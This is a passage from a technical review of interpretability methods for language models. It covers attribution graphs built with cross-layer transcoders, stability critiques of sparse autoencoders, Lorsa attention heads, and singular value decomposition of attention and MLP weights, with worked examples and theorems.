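Cross-layer transcoders shorten chains in which similar features activate each other layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. Its average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

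The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read but may hide real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does the same, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how it works. The extra decoders also increase the compute needed for training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor.

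### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the features that were active on one prompt and their effects on each other. Ameisen and colleagues build one in several stages.

#### The replacement model

They first replaced every MLP layer with the transcoder. In their 18-layer research model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

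Small reconstruction errors grow from layer to layer, so the researchers make the replacement model exact for the prompt under study. They fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. At each layer and token position, they also add back the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction. All activations and logits then match the original. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it even with a useless dictionary.

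#### Nodes and edges

The nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a source s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder, including those through the OV matrices of attention heads. A backward pass that stops at every non-linear step gives all the edges into one target.

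The weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. If a "say Austin" feature gets 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error node, its input is 6 and one-sixth of it is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so that sixth cannot be traced further back.

#### Pruning and scoring

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other one, over paths of all lengths, is

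A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

To prune an attribution graph, researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it, is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through any error node. Suppose a path has four links, and 20% of the input at each link comes from an error node. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Long paths therefore lower the replacement score more than they lower completeness. On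 one prompt from a patent text, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

Allowing more active features can also raise the replacement score. In the *Cross-Layer TopK* comparison, a JumpReLU transcoder had the worst reconstruction of four designs but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the transcoder's 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the leading design.

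#### Grouping the features

Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role into "supernodes". For example, on a prompt that asks for an acronym, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped because only the word's first letter matters. Researchers do this by hand, so the groups depend partly on judgement. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* instead groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On two circuits for capital cities, the resulting graphs had an average completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

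#### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so each claim about the original model is a hypothesis. To test one, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. They hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values over a range of layers and run the later layers as usual.

If feature A feeds directly into feature B, the graph's prediction that lowering A will lower B is correct almost by construction, because the experiment uses the same decoders, encoders and fixed attention weights as the graph. The informative test is whether the effect continues to feature C and the output.

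Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change to the original model and to its exact replacement. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable over the next few steps than over a long chain.

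### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

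In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

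This is good evidence that the model represents the state as a separate step and that this step can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues also set the suppressed features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero often doesn't change the output. Feature activations are never negative on natural text, so the experiments put the model into states it wouldn't reach by itself.

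Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Anthropic later released software for building the graphs on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Training the transcoders has also become easier. With the *CLT-Forge* (2026) library, a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours to train on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

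### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but the weights between transcoder features are the same for all prompts and could, in principle, give a general wiring diagram. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret, partly because large interference weights connect features that are never active together.

Their partial remedy is to multiply each weight V(s→t) by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

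E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t] · V(s→t).

Here E is the average over a large sample of text. For a feature that promotes names of games, this removed many unrelated connections and kept the ones that made sense. But it can make a tiny weight look important if the two features often occur together, and it hides cases where one feature keeps another inactive.

The graphs for single prompts have a similar limitation, because they contain only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one needs to know that these "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

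### Attention

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying "B" from the correct option, but not how it determined which option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these.

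He and colleagues address part of this with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which does for attention layers what transcoders do for MLPs. They train thousands of small heads to predict the output of the original attention layer. Each small head h has a QK part like that of a normal head but writes only one direction, with the strength

z_i = sum over j of A_ij (w · x_j),

where A_ij is the attention from position i to position j, and w is the direction that the head reads. Only the heads with the largest z_i stay active. In Pythia-160M, each layer has about 6,000 Lorsa heads in place of 12 ordinary ones, with 64 active per token. About a quarter of them correspond to operations that the original model spreads over several heads.

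On the prompt "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B moves each number to the last position with three Lorsa heads. For 36, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were easier to interpret than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons and harder in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. But the heads aren't as simple as transcoder features. Each head writes one simple thing, but many features can still contribute to why it attends to a particular token. He et al. found that reducing the size of the QK part hurt performance, so they kept it at 64 dimensions and had groups of heads share it.

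### Reconstruction error

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *CLT-Forge* reports that its transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B leave 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but it tends to be worst on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with random capitals and misspellings, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were errors, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

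Reconstruction may not be the right target, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and passed the result through a learned linear map. This reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than a transcoder, but changed the model's predictions less. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to preserve predictions, while ordinary transcoders are trained only to reconstruct the layer's output.

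### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often divides a general feature into narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specialised as the dictionary grew. In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some cases of a general one, which then stops activating on them. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles.

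Splitting affects causal claims. Ablating one "say during" feature may do little on a given prompt because several other features also promote "during". Grouping features into supernodes works around this for a single prompt, but different prompts need different groups. "Matryoshka" SAEs are designed to learn general and specific features together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report less splitting when they decompose the weights instead.

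### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If an SAE found the model's true features, training it again should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. When the SAEs had 131,000 features, only about 30% were shared. TopK SAEs were less consistent than older SAEs that use a sparsity penalty. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

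Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend sparse dictionaries in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The features that recur across training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each of the others has little effect. Several unstable features together often span the same low-dimensional space in every run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane, so they aren't pure noise. A claim about the whole space may therefore hold up even though claims about its individual features don't.

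The proportion of shared features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 9,800 shared features in a transcoder with 32,000 features, again about 30%, but only 22,000 in one with a million, or about 2%. Shared features are active more often than others, so they still made up 14% of activations in the larger dictionary.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

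Interpretable features might also reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got features that scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from trained models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a feature in its computation.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, they kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This SAE scored almost as well as a normal one on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and slightly better on a causal test (0.73 compared with 0.72). The test swaps features between cities to change one attribute, such as the country of Paris, without changing another, such as its language.

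A similarity of 0.8 still leaves room for learning, because up to 36% of a direction's squared length can be new. When the directions stayed fixed, the causal score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and explained variance for JumpReLU SAEs fell from 0.85 to 0.58. So training does add something, but less than the usual scores suggest.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, but the other three types found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while a related design found 3 of the 3,200. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders.

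### Practical tasks, and neurons again

SAEs have also failed to outperform simpler tools. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to detect concepts in 113 classification tasks and found no advantage over logistic regression on the model's activations. Such comparisons require a known concept and labelled examples. A dictionary may still help researchers find steps in the model's computation that they hadn't thought to look for, as in an attribution graph, but classification tests don't measure that.

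Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly compared transcoder features with individual neurons. The neurons did at least as well as the features from all eight transcoders tested, but transcoders were much better at detecting particular two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons.

They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest, but they are rare in early layers. A copy is active only about a third as often as its neuron, which may make it easier to interpret, since neurons tend to be most consistent when strongly active.

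The copies also best match how the real MLP layer responds to small changes in its input. The other features match it poorly, even when they have clear labels. Bushnaq and colleagues raise a related, more general objection that transcoders use functions of a different form from the network's own. A transcoder can predict a layer's output without showing which of the layer's weights produced it.

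## Reading weight matrices with singular value decomposition

Researchers can also decompose a model's own weights with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard linear algebra operation that splits any matrix into simple pieces. SVD requires no text, training or second network.

### Reading, scaling and writing

SVD rewrites a matrix M as a sum of rank-one terms:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

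The vectors v₁, v₂, … have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors u₁, u₂, …. The singular values σ are positive and run from largest to smallest. Applied to an input x, the matrix gives

Mx = sum over k of σ_k (v_k · x) u_k.

Each term measures how far x extends along v_k, multiplies that by σ_k, and adds the result along u_k. If x extends 0.5 along v₁ and σ₁ is 3, the first term adds 1.5 along u₁. The number of terms equals the rank of M, and keeping only the first r terms gives the closest rank-r approximation to M. Reversing the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the term unchanged, so the choice of which end of a singular direction counts as positive is arbitrary.

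In a head's OV matrix, v_k reads from the source token and u_k is what the head writes at the destination. The QK matrix produces a score instead of a vector, so both of its directions read:

score = (1/√64) × sum over k of σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j).

A term adds a lot to the score only when the destination token x_i has a large component along u_k and the source token x_j has a large component along the matching v_k. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices has at most 64 terms.

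An MLP layer has two matrices to decompose, each with up to 768 terms. In W_in, v_k reads from the residual stream and u_k is a pattern of inputs to the 3,072 neurons. In W_out, v_k reads a pattern of neuron activations and u_k writes to the residual stream. Because the activation function is applied between the two matrices, one can't multiply them into a single matrix, as one can with the value and output weights of an attention head.

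Researchers decompose the products W_QK and W_OV because a change of basis inside the head can alter the singular vectors of the separate factors. For example, if a head has two-dimensional queries and keys, and W_Q and W_K are both diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and keeps the second, then their product is diag(4, 1). Multiplying the second query coordinate by 10 and dividing the second key coordinate by 10 gives W_Q = diag(2, 10) and W_K = diag(2, 0.1). The product and the head's scores stay the same, but the top singular direction of W_Q moves from the first coordinate to the second. MLP layers don't allow this change of basis, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

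### Biases and rotary position encoding

The constant 1 that Ahmad and colleagues append to every input turns each bias into one more column of weights. In GPT-2 small, this makes the QK matrix 769 by 769, while the OV matrix takes 769 numbers in and gives 768 out. The extra entries can matter. With biases, the attention score (before dividing by √64) is

(W_Q x_i + b_Q) · (W_K x_j + b_K).

Multiplying this out gives the usual term plus three others. One of them, b_Qᵀ W_K x_j, depends only on the source token, so it can increase attention to certain tokens from every destination. The other two are the same for all source tokens and cancel in the softmax.

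Position is harder to include. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream, where the QK matrix can read it like anything else. Pythia, Llama and many other newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. They split each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R_i is the rotation at position i, the matrix that compares positions i and j is

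W_QK(i, j) = W_Qᵀ R_iᵀ R_j W_K.

The combined rotation depends only on the distance between the two positions, so the head has a different QK matrix, with its own singular vectors, for each distance. At distance zero the rotations cancel, leaving the ordinary product of the query and key weight matrices.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested whether the distance-zero matrix is still informative. They trained a small artificial head with five rotating pairs of dimensions, turning by between 0.025 and 1 radian per token. The head had to respond to three pairs of features at any distance and to a fourth pair by an amount that varied with distance. The singular vectors of the distance-zero matrix matched all four pairs of features. The head had put the distance-independent features into the slowly rotating dimensions, where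 position hardly changes the score over a context of 16 tokens. In a language model with a context of thousands of tokens, even a slow rotation can become large.

### Projecting singular vectors onto the vocabulary

A singular vector is a list of hundreds of numbers, which people can't interpret directly. In 2022, Millidge and Black translated the singular vectors of GPT-2 medium into tokens. They multiplied each vector by the unembedding, as if it were the final state of the residual stream, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. This works for any singular vector that lies in the residual stream, including the ones that W_in reads.

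The OV matrices of late layers often gave recognisable groups of words. In many heads, the singular vectors covered different parts of one broad theme. In head 10 of layer 22, for example, one direction gave words about writing, others gave words about recordings or newspapers, and another gave words about social media. The first singular vector was usually an exception and gave only very common or very rare tokens. Sometimes the two ends of one direction had opposite meanings, such as fire and ice.

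MLP layers covered more varied subjects, and their singular vectors stayed readable further down the ranking by singular value. In early layers, many directions were unreadable or picked out things like punctuation and word fragments. Millidge and Black had no success with QK matrices, perhaps because these often match tokens by position or grammar instead of meaning. A direction that represents "the previous token", for example, doesn't correspond to any particular set of words.

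To measure how many directions were interpretable, they went through the first 40 singular vectors of W_in in each of the 24 layers, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens shared a meaning, and rejected most doubtful cases. The share of accepted directions rose with depth.

They then automated this work with GPT-3, using one prompt to propose a common theme for each list of tokens and a second to check whether the theme fitted. Among the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, about 40% to 50% passed the check in early layers and 80% to 90% in late ones. The answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt, and GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists. Judged by hand, later singular vectors were less interpretable than the middle ones, but GPT-3's ratings stayed about the same over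 the first 30.

Matrices of random numbers gave no readable groups, so the groups don't come from the unembedding alone. But a readable group may not be a unit of the model's computation, since SVD also produces groups of related words when applied to a table of how often words occur in different documents, an old technique in text search. The projection is most reliable near the end of the model, where a vector written to the stream passes through few layers before the unembedding.

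*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) applies a variant of this method to a head's whole subspace instead of single directions. The variant subtracts the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, scales the result to length 1, and measures how much of it lies in the subspace. Scaling the vectors made less interpretable tokens less prominent. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to CLIP, a model that connects images with text. It decomposes CLIP's OV matrices without using any images.

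### MLP layers and pairs of inputs

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply SVD to the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 family. They call each rank-one term a detector-effector unit: one singular vector detects a pattern, and its response sets how strongly the other is written. They measure each unit's direct contribution to a prediction and report that this is orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a sparse autoencoder or transcoder.

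They also emphasise that the method stays faithful to the original weights. It does in the sense that its terms add up exactly to the matrix, but so do the terms of many other decompositions, so the exact sum doesn't show that these particular units are meaningful. The method also doesn't remove the activation function, which mixes the patterns that W_in writes before W_out reads them.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid this problem by changing the model. Many modern MLP layers compute two projections of the input, pass one through an activation function, and multiply the two neuron by neuron. A bilinear MLP leaves out the activation function:

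MLP(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)],

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and P maps the result back to the residual stream. Every output is now a weighted sum of products of two inputs. For any output direction u, one can therefore collect all the weights into a single symmetric matrix Q and decompose it into eigenvectors e_k with eigenvalues λ_k:

u · MLP(x) = xᵀQx = sum over k of λ_k (e_k · x)².

This describes the layer's output along u exactly, with no interactions between different eigenvectors. A constant 1 in the input accounts for any biases, as in the method of Ahmad and colleagues.

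For example, suppose an output equals x₁x₂, so that it is active only when both inputs are. The decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)/√2]² − ½[(x₁ − x₂)/√2]².

If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, both squares equal ½ and the terms cancel. If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found this structure in a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories. One output feature makes words such as "good" more likely when the current token is a negation such as "not" and the model would otherwise favour words such as "bad". Its two largest eigenvalues in magnitude were 0.62 and −0.66. Activations computed from those two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activations. Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, but the pattern was fairly general. Across three bilinear language models, two eigenvectors were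 enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features, measured only on tokens where the feature was active.

They also tested the method on a problem whose answer they knew, by training an image classifier to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The weights gave one dominant eigenvector, which computed this similarity.

The method doesn't apply to models such as GPT-2 or Llama, whose MLP layers aren't bilinear. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear language models do slightly worse than standard ones when trained on the same amount of data, and equally well when trained for the same time. The method also needs a meaningful output direction. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depended on text. Without such directions, one can rearrange the weights into a matrix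 with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and apply SVD to that.

### Why singular vectors might match features

Readable singular vectors are surprising, because nothing in the definition of SVD refers to meaning. There is a good explanation for networks made only of linear layers. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) cites a 2019 result by Saxe and colleagues that SVD almost fully describes how these networks learn hierarchical concepts. Franco and colleagues looked for an explanation that would cover the QK matrices of attention heads.

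#### The toy experiment

Franco and colleagues extended the toy model from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which a small network compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. Their version had 20 features in 10 dimensions, and each token was a sum of several features. They added an attention head and trained it to attend from one token to another when feature 0 was present in the first and feature 1 in the second. They trained the feature directions and the head together.

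After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value. The corresponding singular vector u matched feature 0, and v matched feature 1. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to recognise 20 such pairs. Each pair matched its own singular direction, and pairs with a stronger effect on attention had larger singular values.

Many features can match singular vectors at once, which is surprising because singular vectors are perpendicular and features in superposition usually aren't. Franco and colleagues found that the features the head used had become perpendicular to the others, which reduced interference when the network reconstructed its input. In a run with four pairs, the singular vectors and features aligned one pair at a time, starting with the strongest.

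#### The theorem

Franco and colleagues also derived which matrix such a head should learn when the features are fixed. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the features that can occur in the destination token, and Y the same for the source token. The head should respond to feature x₁ in the destination and y₁ in the source. Define Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ. When the features occur independently and equally often, these are proportional to the covariance matrices of the tokens. The trained head is then

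W_QK = α(Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

where α is a scale factor. This matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors point along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. Multiplying by the inverse covariance, which Franco and colleagues call whitening, shrinks the directions in which tokens vary most. This makes sense for a detector, because variation in those directions often comes from other features.

The proof has three steps:

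1. The training loss is lowest only if the head's attention weights equal the target weights on every set of tokens.
2. Equal attention weights mean that the scores differ by at most a constant, which disappears when one subtracts the score of one source token from that of another.
3. The tokens vary in every direction, so the remaining differences can agree everywhere only if the two matrices are the same.

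Franco and colleagues define the theorem's target attention using the whitened features, so the proof shows that training would recover the whitened matrix, not that every target would lead to whitening. Their choice of target is reasonable because, when there are more features than dimensions, no matrix can give a nonzero score to exactly one pair of features and zero to all the others, and the whitened matrix is the best least-squares approximation.

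#### A worked case

Suppose Σ_X is diag(4, 1), so the tokens' variance is four times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, and the feature of interest points along (1, 1). The singular vector then points along

Σ_X⁻¹(1, 1) = (0.25, 1).

The singular vector's cosine similarity with the feature is 1.25/(√2 × √1.0625) = 0.86, an angle of about 31 degrees. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X gives back (1, 1), so someone who knows the covariance can undo the distortion. If the variance is equal in all directions, the singular vector matches the feature exactly. But with variances of 100 and 1 and a feature along (3, 1), the singular vector lies along (0.03, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.34.

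Real features are far from evenly spread. Franco and colleagues' second theorem guarantees approximate alignment only when the deviation from even spread is below 0.5. Using sparse autoencoder directions in place of GPT-2's true features, they measured deviations of 10 to 55. They therefore returned to the toy model, fixed the features, and stretched them along one random direction by amounts in roughly this range. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is encouraging, but real features may be unevenly spread in more complicated ways.

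#### Evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the true features in a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If a head attends to a token because of one or two features, and those features match singular vectors, only a few SVD terms should account for the attention. They subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token, then split this difference into its SVD terms.

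The first test used 12 heads of Pythia-160M and a single prompt from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. One to four terms typically added up to the full difference at the end of training, while more were needed at the start. In GPT-2 small, most of the heads examined also needed only a few terms, averaged over 128 prompts. Other terms could still be active, since positive and negative terms can cancel.

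A few large singular values could produce the same result without any features. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, and the attention no longer reduced to a few terms. In several heads, the largest contributions also came from some of the smallest singular values.

This is good evidence that the singular vectors of these heads are special compared with random directions. It doesn't show that each singular vector is a feature, and not all the heads had such a sparse decomposition. The heads also came from a known circuit, so the result may not hold for a typical head. The next section covers another source of evidence, changing singular directions during a run, as in *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024).

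### When singular vectors cannot match features

SVD always returns perpendicular directions, even when the matrix uses directions that aren't. Consider a matrix with two rules. The first reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 0), and the second reads along (0.6, 0.8) and writes along (0, 1). Adding them gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its singular directions are approximately these:

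| Singular value | Reads along | Writes along |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 0.63 | (0.45, −0.89) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Both terms mix the two rules, so neither term matches a single rule. The terms still add up to the right matrix, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem. The toy experiment by Franco and colleagues avoided this because the features could become perpendicular. In a language model, many heads and MLP layers share the same features, and one arrangement of those features may not work for every head and layer.

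SVD also can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, however many features the head responds to. In a toy head with room for 5 pairs of features, Franco and colleagues increased the number of pairs from 5 to 10. The strongest pairs kept their own singular directions, while the weakest all shared the last one. The head could not distinguish those weak pairs, and might respond to the first feature of one pair together with the second feature of another. A later section describes methods meant to get around this limit by learning more pieces than the rank allows.

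Near-ties between singular values cause a third problem. If two singular values are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane is equally valid. If they are almost equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors a lot. For example, the matrix diag(1.01, 1) has singular vectors along the two coordinates. Changing its two off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.01 rotates them by about 32 degrees, although the matrix does almost the same thing as before. Millidge and Black thought the singular values of the OV matrix they plotted were far enough apart to avoid this. When singular values are too close, only the plane is meaningful, not the individual vectors. In their experiments with several pairs, Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different strength, which made ties less likely.

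### What the weights can do and what a run uses

SVD doesn't take any input into account, so even if singular vectors matched features perfectly, it couldn't show which of them contribute to a given prediction. The largest singular value belongs to the direction that the matrix could amplify most, but whether that direction contributes depends on the input and on what later components read.

The toy model with components A and B shows the difference. Suppose A now multiplies a two-dimensional input by the matrix diag(3, 1), and the number a is the second coordinate of the result. In the clean run, the input is (0, 2).

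| Singular direction | Singular value | Input along it | Written | Contribution to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The value of a is 2, as before, and all of it comes from the smaller singular value, because the input has no component in the larger one's direction. If the input were (5, 2) instead, the first direction would contribute 15, by far the largest part of A's output. The value of a would still be 2, because a depends only on the second coordinate.

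In head 11.7, a direction with a large singular value was also almost equally active on "he" and "she" prompts in the pronoun task. Ranking directions by singular value is therefore a poor way to find the cause of a particular prediction. It is necessary to multiply σ_k by the reading v_k · x, and then check how the rest of the model uses the result.

#### Comparing heads without singular values

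Singular values can also mislead when researchers compare two heads to see whether one feeds the other. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* proposed a composition score, which multiplies a matrix from an earlier head by one from a later head and measures the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that one or two directions with large singular values can dominate this score. They instead compare the subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that the other reads from, treating all directions in each subspace equally:

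overlap = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

The angles θ measure how closely the two subspaces line up, one dimension at a time. The overlap is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures agreed well over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. The correlation fell to between −0.25 and 0.19 among the pairs that either measure put in its top 3%, and researchers use the highest scores to find connections. The overlap measure gave a high score to the connection from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the query of name mover 9.6, which fits the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found by path patching. A high overlap shows that the first head can influence the second, but the weights alone don't show on which prompts it does.

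#### Measuring which directions a layer uses

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured how much of a layer's actual output lies along its singular directions. They ran Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and scored each direction by its average share of the output's squared length, minus the share for a random direction. They then compared the top singular directions of each whole matrix with directions from a "tiled" SVD, which cuts the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposes each block separately. In layer 18, the results were:

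| Matrix | Whole-matrix SVD | Tiled SVD |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.016 | 0.172 |
| Attention output | 0.102 | 0.383 |

The average share of output per direction is a misleading basis for Manvi and Tajreen's conclusion that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises the layer's real output poorly. With their default settings, the comparison uses 36 directions for the MLP matrix and 8 for the attention matrix. Whole-matrix singular directions are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1, and 8 of them can average at most 0.125. If the table uses those defaults, the attention average of 0.102 means that the 8 directions together carried about 82% of the attention output, and the 36 MLP directions carried about 58% of the MLP output. The shares of the 8 tiled directions add up to more than 3, which is possible only because those directions overlap heavily. The results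 show that the tiled directions are individually stronger, but not that the whole-matrix directions miss most of the output.

Their experiments also revealed a more basic difficulty. Two kinds of matrices, the value weights and one of the two input matrices in the MLP, failed their tests when they used the stored weights. Gemma's MLP multiplies the output of that input matrix, neuron by neuron, by a gate that it computes from the same input. The effective matrix therefore changes from token to token. Manvi and Tajreen replaced it with a version in which they multiplied each neuron's weights by the average value of its gate on the Wikipedia text:

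W* = diag(average gate values) × W_up.

This version passed, although the researchers had set the thresholds themselves and searched over several settings for each matrix. The corrected matrix is closer to what the layer does on typical text, but it no longer depends only on the weights. A gate that is open on half of all tokens and closed on the rest averages one half, a value it may never take on any token.

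## Testing singular directions by intervention

SVD splits a head's OV or QK matrix into as many as 64 terms, but the weights alone don't show which terms a prediction depends on. To find out, researchers change individual terms, run the model, and observe the effect on its attention or answer.

### Scoring the connection between two heads

The composition score of Elhage and colleagues measures how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes:

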